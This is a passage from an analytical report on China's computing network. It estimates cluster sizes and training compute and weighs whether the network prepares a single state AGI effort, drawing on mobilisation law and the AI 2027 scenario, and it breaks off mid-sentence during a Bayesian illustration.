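Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom announced a training run on mixed chips over a longer distance, 1,500 km, according to Purple Mountain Laboratories. Purple Mountain complains that organisations running such tests rarely publish the details. The Shanghai laboratory also offers a platform called DeepLink, which uses common communication protocols to combine chips from different makers. Huanqiu quotes its head, Wang Hui, as saying that Chinese work on large multi-chip systems is still scattered and lacks a shared framework.

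### Are the links good enough?

The number of trunk cables serving the hubs, 145, is a poor measure of the capacity available for training. A cable contains many fibres, and each fibre carries many wavelengths of light. China Telecom's recent equipment sends 800 gigabits per second on one wavelength, so four wavelengths could carry the 3.2 terabits per second of its Beijing-Tianjin test. A carrier could probably provide that on many routes, but it would have to install the equipment and set aside the capacity.

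China Securities Journal reports that official guidelines for data infrastructure call for all-optical connections of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between the hubs and the places that need computing power. The NDRC also wants to moderately expand the direct lines between hubs by 2030. These targets cover connection speed but don't guarantee a dedicated connection for any single training job.

Several Chinese groups have shown that data can travel fast over long distances. Liang and colleagues ran experiments on a live network between Shenzhen and Zhongwei, 2,100 km apart, and concluded that an adapted version of ordinary data-centre technology could approach the limits of the fibre. China Mobile reached 70 gigabits per second over 5,000 km, according to 中国电子报. At that speed, the trillion-parameter update would take 229 seconds. Exchanging it every 100 steps would take up about 10 percent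 of the time, which is inconvenient but workable.

Bulk transfers are easier than training, because the parts of a file can arrive in any order and a short pause does no harm. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the Future Network Test Facility sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours. That is an average of 100 gigabits per second, twice the capacity of the reserved channel in the demonstration, so the total probably includes data sent over a second channel. A transfer like this could move a training data set west overnight, but it doesn't test whether thousands of chips can stay synchronised.

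Cost may no longer be the main obstacle. At Fang's price of 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year for a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing, four lines would cost 0.8 to 1.2 million yuan a year, and a 3.2-terabit link would cost 6.4 to 9.6 million. Renting 1,024 chips for a year at Jiuzhang Yunji's retail price of 18 yuan an hour would cost about 161 million yuan, so the faster link would add 4 to 6 percent to the rental cost.

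These figures assume that the price per line stays the same for 32 lines. They are also for a fairly short route, and a line between Gansu and Shanghai would certainly cost more. The carriers own the fibre, which gives them an advantage and helps to explain why China Telecom has run the largest tests on fast links.

### Which sites could join a run now

Tightly coupled training is realistic across two or three sites. They would need a reserved link of several terabits per second, the same make of chip and preferably one operator. The largest combination of chip count and distance with published results is about 1,000 chips over 500 km of fibre. According to Purple Mountain Laboratories, companies that train general-purpose models use at most three sites, choose matching chips and would rather move servers closer together than train over long distances.

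Runs with infrequent exchanges can include more sites. Nine clusters have trained a model together in production, and the servers that held their shared model were idle more than 95 percent of the time, so they could have handled more clusters. Li and colleagues expect their design to have trouble only at roughly hundreds of clusters. Since distance matters little with this method, a run with one large cluster in each of the eight hubs looks technically possible today.

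Each site needs enough memory to hold the whole model. According to Li and colleagues, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes for 100 billion parameters. With 64 gigabytes per chip, a site would need at least 25 chips for a model of that size and at least 250 for a trillion parameters. The real minimum is higher because the chips also have to store intermediate results. Many of China's idle centres with fewer than 500 chips could therefore help train only a fairly small model, or would be so slow that their updates would be of little use.

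The owners would also have to agree to commit their clusters to the run. In the 33-day run, each cluster worked only on that model while it took part. A local data centre with paying customers could not easily promise that, and idle hours at night would be little use for a run that lasts weeks. Purple Mountain Laboratories' scheduler can combine clusters with different owners and displace lower-priority jobs. But if more urgent work takes over one cluster in a joint job, the scheduler releases all the others as well.

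The nine clusters in the Di-PS run had a combined nominal speed of about 3.3 EFLOPS, roughly that of 3,300 H100s. That was about 0.13 percent of China's official AI capacity in September 2026.

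## Where large numbers of chips are being put in one place

Besides linking data centres, the government is promoting the concentration of chips at single sites, which doesn't require a network between data centres. MIIT's five-year plan for the communications industry, issued in September 2026, calls for "orderly" deployment of clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerators, according to China.com.cn. The plan also sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2030, about four and a half times the June 2026 total.

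China had built 42 "large" AI clusters by the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's summary of the NDA's annual report. The summary doesn't define "large", but Chinese officials usually use the term for clusters of at least 10,000 chips. If that definition applies here, the 42 clusters held at least 420,000 chips. At 0.49 PFLOPS each, the speed of the chips in one recent Chinese system, they would supply 206 EFLOPS, or 13 percent of the official total at the time. The real share is probably higher, because some clusters are well above the minimum size.

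### The Zhengzhou core node

The largest known cluster of Chinese chips is in Zhengzhou, in central China's Henan province, outside all eight hubs. It is the "core node" of the national supercomputing internet, a platform, backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology, where users can rent time on supercomputers and AI clusters. Sugon, which China Daily describes as a state-backed server maker, built the cluster. Published accounts do not name the cluster's legal owner.

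The core node of China's national supercomputing internet began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with more than 30,000 Chinese accelerators and had 60,000 by 14 April, as Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports. It opened formally on 8 July with more than 100,000, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). Two days later, Sugon announced that it had completed the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. A China Securities Journal reporter who visited the site found that the Sugon 8000 is the core node. The figures of 30,000, 60,000 and 100,000 are therefore successive totals for one project, and adding them would count the same chips more than once.

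Sugon puts 640 accelerators in one cabinet and joins 16 cabinets into a system of 10,240 (李, 2025, *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*). The network that links the cabinets in Zhengzhou can connect more than 110,000 accelerators, with a delay of 0.9 microseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels about 180 metres in that time, so spreading the machine over several cities would add far more delay than its own network does.

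The machine's published uses are mostly scientific. 央视新闻's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026) reports that the machine supports more than 300 kinds of task in 26 fields, including new materials, drug development and AI. The largest job with a published size used 45,000 chips to simulate matter atom by atom for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology.

Henan Daily, which reported that job, also describes a research institute in the province that is building a database of cancer treatment targets. One of its training runs used to take about 500 GPUs and 400,000 chip-hours, which is 33 days of continuous work. The institute rented those GPUs from commercial providers, and its runs often stopped because a provider took the chips back or other customers were ahead in the queue. A large public cluster can help such a user even if no single job ever fills it.

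Large AI models have not yet used the whole machine. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told China Securities Journal in July that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He said that engineering problems remained and that using so many cards would hardly improve a model's performance. Leading Chinese AI companies had completed full pretraining runs at the 10,000-card scale, so for training the machine was working more like ten separate clusters than one. Li's account is credible because Sugon would benefit from saying that models could use all the cards.

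By October, more than 20 applications were running on the full system, according to Wang and Ma's *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026). The ten applications that Sugon presented at the time included work on the properties of materials, simulations of celestial bodies, weather, crop breeding and energy exploration. Training large language models was not among the fields listed.

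The node also handles requests for more than 400 AI models. Li said that if it did nothing else, it could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's token use. His figure is realistic. By the earlier estimate, all of China's token use takes about 97 EFLOPS of actual output, so that share would take 5 to 10 EFLOPS. That is 10 to 20 percent of the machine's nominal speed of about 49 EFLOPS, which is plausible for inference.

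*国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) reports that universities, companies and individuals can all apply to use the node. The supercomputing internet also publishes a count of the jobs it runs, which MIIT and the NDA have not done for their own platforms. It had run 196 million jobs by the end of 2025, with a peak of 1.03 million in one day, according to 环球网. But a job can range from a few seconds on one processor to weeks on thousands of accelerators, so the count does not show how busy the chips were.

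### Clusters owned by carriers and private companies

The other large sites are smaller than Zhengzhou, are still at the planning stage or have owners who publish little about them.

| Site | Owner or operator | Chips | Stated use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou | Built by Sugon; owner not named | Over 100,000 | Science, industry, AI training and inference | Running |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | Equivalent to 32,000 H100s | Probably Alibaba's own work | Running |
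| Hohhot | China Mobile | About 20,000 | Models for oil, universities and grassland | Running |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao hub | China Telecom | 10,000-card class | Training and testing large models | Running |
| Southern China | Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom | 10,000 | Training and inference | Opened by April 2026 |
| Wuhu | Huawei and the three carriers | Not published | Inference for nearby cities | Planned in 2025; current status unclear |
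| Gigawatt parks | China Mobile | Not published | AI data centres | Under development |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, data centres and models, assesses the site in *Alibaba Zhangbei* using satellite images and estimates of power use. It believes Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20 there, which is slower than the H100. If so, matching 32,000 H100s would take about 210,000 chips. Zhangbei may therefore have twice as many chips as Zhengzhou but less capacity by the official measure. The estimate is rough, and an earlier Epoch list put the site at 66,000 H100-equivalents.

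China Mobile's cluster in Hohhot shows how hard it is to keep thousands of chips working together. 经济参考报 reports that the cluster's longest uninterrupted training run lasted 22 days, which the newspaper describes as advanced for the industry. A 90-day run interrupted every 22 days would stop about four times. Engineers regularly save the model's state, so a stop does not ruin the run, but they lose the work done since the last save and the time it takes to restart.

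The operators also say that the cluster's "linear speedup" is above 90 percent, meaning that adding chips increases output almost in proportion. This figure does not show how close each chip comes to its nominal speed.

China Telecom's new cluster is more clearly intended for training large models. Liu Zhijun, who leads the planning and construction of the data centre, told CCTV News (央视新闻) that it could cut the training time for a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. The Alibaba and China Telecom site, which uses Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips, is for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Joshi (2026), in *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*.

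English-language reports treat Wuhu as a national AI project more often than any other site. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes plans to turn 760 acres of farmland on a river island into a "data island". The nickname comes from an executive at one of the project's suppliers and refers to Stargate, a $500 billion American project. The Wuhu site would have four owners, each with its own data centres, and its stated purpose is to answer AI requests from cities such as Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing. Neither fact suggests that the site would work as a single machine for training.

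China Mobile's parks could eventually be much larger than any of these. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the company is deploying gigawatt-level parks and that the "contracted scale" of its AI data centres exceeds 7 gigawatts. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) says a server with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts. If cooling and other overhead add 10 percent, a gigawatt would power about 710,000 H100s, and 7 gigawatts about 5 million.

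That is more than twice China's official AI capacity in June 2026, so most of the 7 gigawatts is presumably still unbuilt or empty. Chinese chips generally do less work per watt, which would reduce the parks' computing capacity. A gigawatt park, once full, would still have several times the capacity of the Zhengzhou node.

### How much training one site can do

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The number a cluster can perform is

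$$C = N \times s \times e \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the nominal speed of each chip in operations per second, $e$ is the share of that speed the run achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds.

Sugon's 10,240-card system has a published speed of just over 5 EFLOPS, or about 0.49 PFLOPS per card. With the 60,000 chips Zhengzhou had in April, an efficiency of 30 percent and a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the result is

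$$60{,}000 \times 0.49 \times 10^{15} \times 0.30 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

The full 100,000 chips would give about 1.1 × 10^26 if a model could use them all at the same efficiency. Li's remarks suggest that no model could in July. At the 10,000-card scale, where companies have completed training runs, the result is 1.1 × 10^25.

Sugon has not published the number format for its 5 EFLOPS. If it is an 8-bit figure, the 16-bit speed is probably about half that. Huawei's newest large unit joins 1,024 chips and reaches 1 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. That is 0.98 PFLOPS per chip, or probably about 0.49 at 16 bits. Sugon's cards would therefore be about as fast as Huawei's if the 5 EFLOPS is a 16-bit figure, and half as fast if it is an 8-bit one.

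An engineer's comparison on Chinese television supports the total of 49 EFLOPS for Zhengzhou, although it doesn't settle the question of precision. Bu Jingde, a chief engineer at the national research centre for high-performance computers, said that the machine calculates as much in one second as all of humanity could in 200 years. If 8 billion people each do one calculation per second, 200 years of work comes to 5 × 10^19 operations, and doing that in one second requires 50 EFLOPS.

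Another official comparison is much too high by this measure. In February, Cao Zhennan of the same research centre said the core node equalled a fifth to a quarter of China's total computing power in 2025. The node then had 30,000 chips, which provide about 15 EFLOPS, or 1 percent of the official AI total of 1,590 EFLOPS. Cao may have been counting 64-bit scientific computing, for which China has far less capacity.

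The assumptions about efficiency and time matter less than the number of chips. Using Berg and Ho's assumptions of 40 percent efficiency and 100 days would raise each result by about half.

### Comparison with the largest training runs

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The table compares it with other models' training runs and with what several sites could do in 90 days at 30 percent efficiency. The estimates for the other models come from Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* and Berg and Ho.

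| Model or site | Operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 Sugon chips for 90 days | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Doubao-pro, from ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Zhengzhou with 60,000 chips for 90 days | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Zhengzhou with 100,000 chips for 90 days | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative estimate) | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Meta's Prometheus site for 90 days | 1.8 × 10^27 |
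| All of China's official capacity for 90 days | 5.1 × 10^27 |

On paper, the full Zhengzhou machine could train a model on the scale of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It would need about 13 months to match the computing used to train Grok 4, which came out two months later. Newer models have probably used more than Grok 4, but their developers seldom publish enough to estimate how much. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 floating-point operations by July 2026.

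The largest American sites are far bigger than Zhengzhou. Epoch AI's *largest data center compute* puts Meta's Prometheus at 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and an Amazon site used by Anthropic at 690,000 in March. Zhengzhou's 49 EFLOPS equal about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Prometheus has about 15 times Zhengzhou's nominal capacity and a third of China's official national total. These figures make it hard to believe Henan Daily's description of Zhengzhou as the world's only single cluster of 100,000 cards.

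China's 5.1 × 10^27 comes from applying the same formula to the 2,185 EFLOPS reported for June 2026. It is an upper limit that no real project could reach, because every data centre in the country would have to stop serving its customers for three months, and chips of many makes in thousands of buildings would have to work on one model as efficiently as chips in a single hall. The official total is also uncertain by a third or more. Even at this limit, the run would be only about twice the 2.5 × 10^27 that the trend implies for a single American run.

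### How many sites a very large run would need

Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take 214 EFLOPS at 30 percent efficiency, or about 437,000 of Sugon's chips. That much computing power is 10 percent of China's official capacity in June 2026, so the country has enough chips in total. The number of sites needed depends on how many chips each one has.

| Chips at each site | Sites needed |
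|---|---|
| 100,000, as in Zhengzhou | 5 |
| 20,000, as in Hohhot | 22 |
| 10,000 | 44 |
| 500 | 875 |

The table favours the small sites because it assumes that joining them doesn't reduce efficiency. Five sites is fewer than the nine clusters that have already trained a model together, although those were much smaller. With 10,000-chip clusters, the project would need slightly more than the 42 that existed at the end of 2025. With 500-chip centres, 875 owners or managers would have to commit their chips for three months, and there would be more sites than the designers of the nine-cluster system expect it to handle well.

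A concentrated effort would almost certainly use a few large sites and ignore most of the idle local data centres. Building one bigger site would be easier still. A gigawatt park full of chips as efficient as the H100 could match the computing used to train Grok 4 in about a month. Sugon has started work on a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing research institute that works on AI for science.

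Filling a 100,000-card cluster with chips moved from idle centres would save less than half the cost of building it. Yang Lin, an analyst at the brokerage Guotai Haitong, told China Securities Journal that in clusters of that size, networks, cooling, power and cabinets now cost more than the GPUs.

Chips are more concentrated by owner than by site. Berg and Ho estimate that putting all American AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing as it has now. In China, the official total is 45 times the capacity of Zhengzhou, but ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered data-centre capacity. If its share of AI chips is similar, combining all of China's computing would give ByteDance about five times what it has now, close to the American estimate. An official who wanted a very large run soon might do better to work with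 one big company than to connect hundreds of local centres.

The large sites already have users, who would have to give up computing capacity for such a run. Zhengzhou's users include drug researchers, materials scientists and AI companies, while Hohhot is used for an oil model and a university assistant. Alibaba probably needs Zhangbei for its own services. A 90-day run on all of Zhengzhou's chips would occupy the whole machine for a quarter of the year.

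## Whether the network prepares for one concentrated effort

The public evidence better supports the view that China's computing network is meant to fill idle data centres than the view, held by some analysts, that it has a larger purpose. In the strongest version of the analysts' view, the state would give much of the country's AI computing to one laboratory or project trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The state could redirect a great deal of computing, but most of its power to do so comes from ownership and law, and it would have that power without the network.

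### The case for a concentrated effort

The clearest argument that the network prepares for one concentrated effort is in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Harithas calls the network China's "most ambitious effort at centralizing compute resources". He projects 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China. But a single lab trains each frontier model, so China could keep up for some years by giving one lab enough chips. Harithas expects clusters of 100,000 chips or more for this purpose. The strategy would fail once a single model needed millions of chips, which he thinks could happen by 2030.

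The premise is sound. Matching the computing used for Grok 4 would take only about a tenth of China's official capacity running for 90 days, so concentrating capacity matters more than the national total. But Harithas reasons from what a Chinese planner ought to do, and cites no order, budget or site that shows planners doing it. The essay also doesn't explain how the network is connected to giant clusters, although either could exist without the other.

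The essay makes China's position look worse than it was. It compares 8,840 EFLOPS at five American companies with China's target of 300 EFLOPS, a ratio of about 30 to 1. The American figure assumes 4 PFLOPS per H100, roughly four times the chip's nominal 16-bit speed, while the Chinese target was in the slower 32-bit format. At 16 bits, the figures would be about 2,200 and 600 EFLOPS, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. Harithas also suggests that the 300-EFLOPS target may have been a feint to hide China's ambitions. This seems unlikely, since Chinese agencies later openly reported a rise from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 2,592 in September 2026.

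In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a "believer" and a "skeptic", on whether China was racing to build AGI. As evidence of political will, the believer points out that the Politburo called for the development of AGI in 2023 and that Gao Wen described AI in February 2025 as a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Gao's remark is relevant to the network because his laboratory hosts the NDRC's monitoring platform, but the roadmap he later gave for the network covers only monitoring and dispatch. The believer also cites the Bank of China's plan to put 1 trillion yuan into AI over five years. The bank's chairman named computing centres in the eight hubs as a priority. The rest of the debate discusses AGI and centralisation in general, not the network.

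*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and SCSP, an American foundation that works on technological competition, covers East Data West Computing in detail. It describes data centre construction as a state-directed campaign and the Chinese military as a central beneficiary. Of 856 owners, operators, suppliers and parent companies, 88 had ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under American restrictions. Those ties include being a registered supplier to the military, which doesn't show that the military uses the company's data centre. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center is a stronger example because it advertises "smart military" services such as drone development.

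Military use of scattered data centres is different from one national project. In the same study, Strider found 207 AI data centres, with at least one in every provincial-level region except Tibet. The 94 operating centres with a known capacity averaged about 3,700 PFLOPS, less than a tenth of the Zhengzhou cluster's capacity. Strider and SCSP also note that the central government has no overarching policy on AGI.

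Some analysts who think China is racing towards AGI do not expect a giant training run. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) connect Wuhan's computing centres to both China Computing NET and a state-backed AGI effort. The effort they describe relies on AI that learns by acting in real or simulated surroundings, including a simulation of a whole society. Wuhan's main AI centre had 400 PFLOPS in September 2024, about as much as 400 H100s.

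Wilcox's newsletter piece *The Chinese Document That Changes Everything About AI Competition* makes the most dramatic claim about the network itself, that within eighteen months the system could control more computing than all Western military systems combined. Wilcox reads the guidelines for the monitoring and dispatch platform as a blueprint for state power, and the evidence includes a phrase about strengthening the hubs' function as a "reservoir". But only about 7 percent of national capacity was open to dispatch at the end of 2025, and being able to send jobs to a data centre doesn't give the platform control of it.

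### What *AI 2027* expected to happen by now

The most detailed picture of a concentrated Chinese effort is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of AI development published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In its chapter on mid-2026, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by "DeepCent", an invented company, and share their methods, data and computing. China builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI computing capacity, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the Tianwan site.

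This chapter doesn't mention the national computing network. The merger in the scenario comes from a political decision and the construction of a new site, and doesn't involve linking local data centres.

As of December 2026, however, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are still separate companies. Forkast reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, with a filing planned for late 2026 and trading expected in the second quarter of 2027. Both companies have state-backed investors, which gives the government some influence, but it would be unusual for firms about to merge to raise money separately.

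The chips are also too spread out for the scenario. Half of the official total for June 2026 would equal about 1.1 million H100s, while Zhengzhou, the largest known cluster of Chinese chips, equals about 50,000. China added 407 EFLOPS between the end of June and the end of September. If 80 percent of that had gone to one site, it would have gained more than six times Zhengzhou's capacity.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, stresses that it is highly uncertain but describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, so these dates are a fair test. The result is evidence against a merger in 2026 but does not rule out a later one. The group has changed its timelines since publishing the scenario.

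### The case against, and how strong it is

As Zhang (2026) reports in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, the NDRC said in June 2026 that market forces would play a decisive role. By itself, this statement is weak evidence against a single state project. Officials would probably say the same if they were preparing one, since announcing it could lead to tighter American export controls. The market's "decisive role" has also been a stock phrase in Party documents since 2013, when the leadership applied it to the whole economy. And a promise about how companies build data centres in ordinary times doesn't limit what the state can do with them in a crisis.

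Instructions to local governments and companies are better evidence of the network's purpose than statements to journalists, because the recipients spend money carrying them out. The published instructions call for common identifiers, online marketplaces, payment by use and vouchers for small firms. All of this takes effort, and very little of it would help one national laboratory. The government could still secretly reserve a few large sites for a single project, but that project would have little to do with the public network.

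The five-year plan partly supports both readings. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that it calls for exploring AGI as well as ultra-large clusters, and also aims to lower computing costs for small firms. Kendra Schaefer explains the network as a response to export controls, which push China to get more work out of the chips it has. Harithas starts from the same shortage but concludes that the network prepares for a concentrated effort. The shortage can't show which reading is right, because it gives planners a reason both to fill idle data centres and to give one laboratory more chips.

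The division of responsibilities is a better argument. The NDRC and MIIT run separate monitoring platforms, and the science ministry backs the supercomputing internet. Leaders who wanted one authority over the country's chips would be unlikely to choose this arrangement. But Chinese ministries often build competing systems until somebody more senior intervenes. CSIS points to the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023 under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, as a sign of growing central authority. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate, however, quotes Ding as saying that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The separate platforms are therefore good evidence that nobody has imposed a single command yet, but weaker evidence about whether this will change.

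The number of owners would also make a merger difficult. Hanso lists 29 organisations that have invested in the hubs and cluster areas or deployed models there, including five banks, the appliance maker Midea and Amazon Web Services. Strider and SCSP count 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. These counts overstate the difficulty, because the state controls many of the organisations. The state could also ignore the small owners and deal with the few that have very large clusters.

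The skeptic argues that China's money and chips are spread too thinly for an AGI race. The target for MIIT's AGI-labelled projects was data centres with just 1,024 GPUs by 2025, and the Bank of China's trillion yuan would also pay for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The skeptic adds that China had enough chips for several 100,000-chip clusters, but no investor was bringing them together. ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case the stronger one.

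One part of it is now out of date, since the Zhengzhou cluster passed 100,000 chips in July 2026. That growth makes a concentrated effort more feasible than it was in early 2025. The growth is weaker evidence of intent, because the cluster serves hundreds of kinds of scientific and industrial work and holds about 2 percent of national capacity.

Analysts also find it hard to say which Chinese lab would lead such an effort. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos might appear. In one scenario, the model stays inside labs and government ministries. The article credits the imaginary model to Z.ai but says the real one could come from Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen or another lab. The likely leader would be more obvious if one lab were already receiving a large share of the country's chips.

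### How the state could reassign capacity

The state can most easily redirect the capacity it already owns. China Mobile said in spring 2025 that it had 43 EFLOPS of AI capacity and had connected 21 AI centres and three national supercomputing centres. The company said it could dispatch a sixth of the national total, according to the technology news site Laoyaoba (2025). That share probably covers all kinds of computing, because 43 EFLOPS was about 5 percent of the AI capacity that MIIT counted in June 2025.

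The Party chooses the carriers' senior managers, so they would find it hard to refuse an instruction to free some clusters, though they would still have to compensate or disappoint paying customers. The reported 2-trillion-yuan programme would make such an instruction more powerful.

The NDRC approves new projects, which gives it influence over where future chips go, but it can't use that power to take chips from an existing customer. Regulators can put pressure on private companies in other ways. ChinaTalk's skeptic recalls that Alibaba fell out of favour during the government's crackdown on technology companies, and that some firms wait months for a licence to offer generative AI. A company in that position might agree to a request it could legally refuse.

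A government that was not in a hurry could simply pay. The five-year plan already supports government purchases of computing services. At Jiuzhang Yunji's retail price of 18 yuan for an hour at 312 TFLOPS, the 214 EFLOPS needed to match Grok 4's training in 90 days (2,160 hours) would cost

$$\frac{214{,}000\ \text{PFLOPS}}{0.312\ \text{PFLOPS}} \times 2{,}160\ \text{hours} \times 18\ \text{yuan} \approx 27\ \text{billion yuan}$$

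That is a little over 1 percent of the reported 2-trillion-yuan programme. Finding so many chips at a few large sites would be harder than paying for them, because other customers already use most of the chips there.

The dispatch platforms currently add little to these powers, because no published plan authorizes anyone to assign an owner's chips through them. Technology would be a smaller obstacle, since Purple Mountain Laboratories' scheduler can already displace low-priority jobs. Officials would mainly need a rule giving a state project the highest priority and contracts requiring owners to accept it.

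### Requisition in war and emergencies

In a war, the government could take over data centres directly. The National Defence Law allows national or local mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" come under threat, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). A separate law sets out the procedure. The National Defense Mobilization Law dates from 2010, and China revised it in 2026. The details below come from the draft revision of April 2026, so the final text may differ. Under the draft, requisition works as follows:

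1. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides to mobilise all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures first and report to the committee at the same time.
2. A unit of the armed forces, the armed police or the militia states what it needs.
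3. If official reserves cannot meet the need in time, a government at county level or above can requisition facilities, equipment and premises. It registers them and gives the owner a receipt.
4. The government returns the property after use and pays fair compensation for direct losses.

The draft obliges every organisation to accept a lawful requisition, and a company that refuses would be forced to comply and might be fined. It exempts household necessities, the essential property of welfare institutions such as nurseries and care homes, and anything exempt under other laws. It does not mention computing power, but its definition of civilian resources includes facilities and equipment for production and services, which would naturally cover a data centre. Once mobilisation begins, the government can also take control of the telecommunications, information-network and energy industries,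 which might be a quicker way to direct the carriers than requisitioning their buildings one by one.

The draft adds "development interests" to the 2010 text's reasons for mobilisation. In principle, the phrase could cover an economic threat such as a technology blockade. But requisition starts with a request from the armed forces and ends with the return of the property, so it would be an awkward way to supply a civilian laboratory with chips for several years.

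Requisition powers are narrower in peacetime. The draft leaves requisition for military exercises to separate rules. China's Emergency Response Law lets governments temporarily take over equipment and premises during natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and public-security incidents, which do not include competition in AI. *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne, 2024) likewise describes requisition of public and private resources as a power for wars and other crises.

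Two of the draft's peacetime duties could matter more for the network. One would require the government to keep an up-to-date survey of resources that could support mobilisation, and the computing platforms hold the kind of data this survey would need. Recorded Future's *Inside China's National Defense Mobilization Reform* (2022) describes earlier surveys of this type, relying mainly on a draft document by the military's mobilisation department. 丁 and 贾 (2019) reported in a military newspaper that mobilisation officials who asked local departments for information were often turned away, and that the figures followed different standards.

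The other duty concerns a catalogue of construction projects and products that have to meet defence requirements. The NDRC, the State Council's planning department, prepares it with the military, and both the State Council and the Central Military Commission approve it. Officials have to consult the military at the planning stage of projects in the catalogue. The draft doesn't list the catalogue's contents, so it is unclear whether they include data centres.

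Chinese military writing supports the general idea of using civilian technology in war. *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* quotes a March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the military's main newspaper, on integrating civilian technologies and infrastructure directly into the combat system. Hoffman argues there that the draft law makes models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 assets that the state can mobilise. That is true, but it also covers lorries, hospitals and warehouses, so it can't show that the government has a special plan for AI.

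The legal drafts don't treat computing as a separate resource. The mobilisation draft adds data and software to what military suppliers must stockpile or provide first, but leaves out computing power. A January 2026 draft law on state reserves lists farm products, energy, minerals, important equipment and emergency supplies. Its opening articles don't name computing either, although "important equipment" could include chips. These omissions are only weak evidence against a developed plan to mobilise computing, because such a plan would probably be secret.

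### A useful option or a plan

The network gives the state options whether or not its designers intended them. An official who needed chips for an urgent project could look up idle ones on the monitoring platform instead of spending days on phone calls. The same information helps a start-up that wants cheap computing, so we can't tell from the platform's existence which use its designers had in mind.

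This option is less useful for a large training run than it seems. The NDRC could find the owners of China's few dozen large clusters without a live platform, and most of the small centres the platform would help it find could contribute little to a frontier model.

The network would be more useful to a concentrated effort that needed to run many copies of a model. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading American company uses about 200,000 copies of one model to do research. Copies can work in different data centres, so ordinary dispatch could spread them across the country. This supports the view that the network prepares for a concentrated effort better than an argument based on joint training does.

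But the argument has a security problem. Every data centre that runs the model needs a copy of its parameters, and each copy gives spies another chance to steal them. A government that valued the model highly would probably keep it at a few guarded sites, as China does in the scenario. The argument works better for models that are already public or for routine military and government work.

Planning one concentrated effort would require decisions that keeping the option open doesn't. Somebody would have to choose the project, reserve chips for it, decide which customers lose access and give one body the authority to settle disputes. Those decisions would leave traces in budgets, contracts and the movement of chips, even if the government announced nothing.

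### Why a dispatch platform is weak evidence

The existence of a dispatch platform should change anyone's mind only to the extent that such a platform is more likely under one reading of the network than under the other. This follows from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent belief that the network prepares for a concentrated effort. If it does, the chance that the government would build a dispatch platform is perhaps 95 percent. But a government that only wanted to fill idle data centres would also want such a platform, with a chance of perhaps 85 percent. These numbers are illustrative. After learning that the platform exists, the analyst's belief should be

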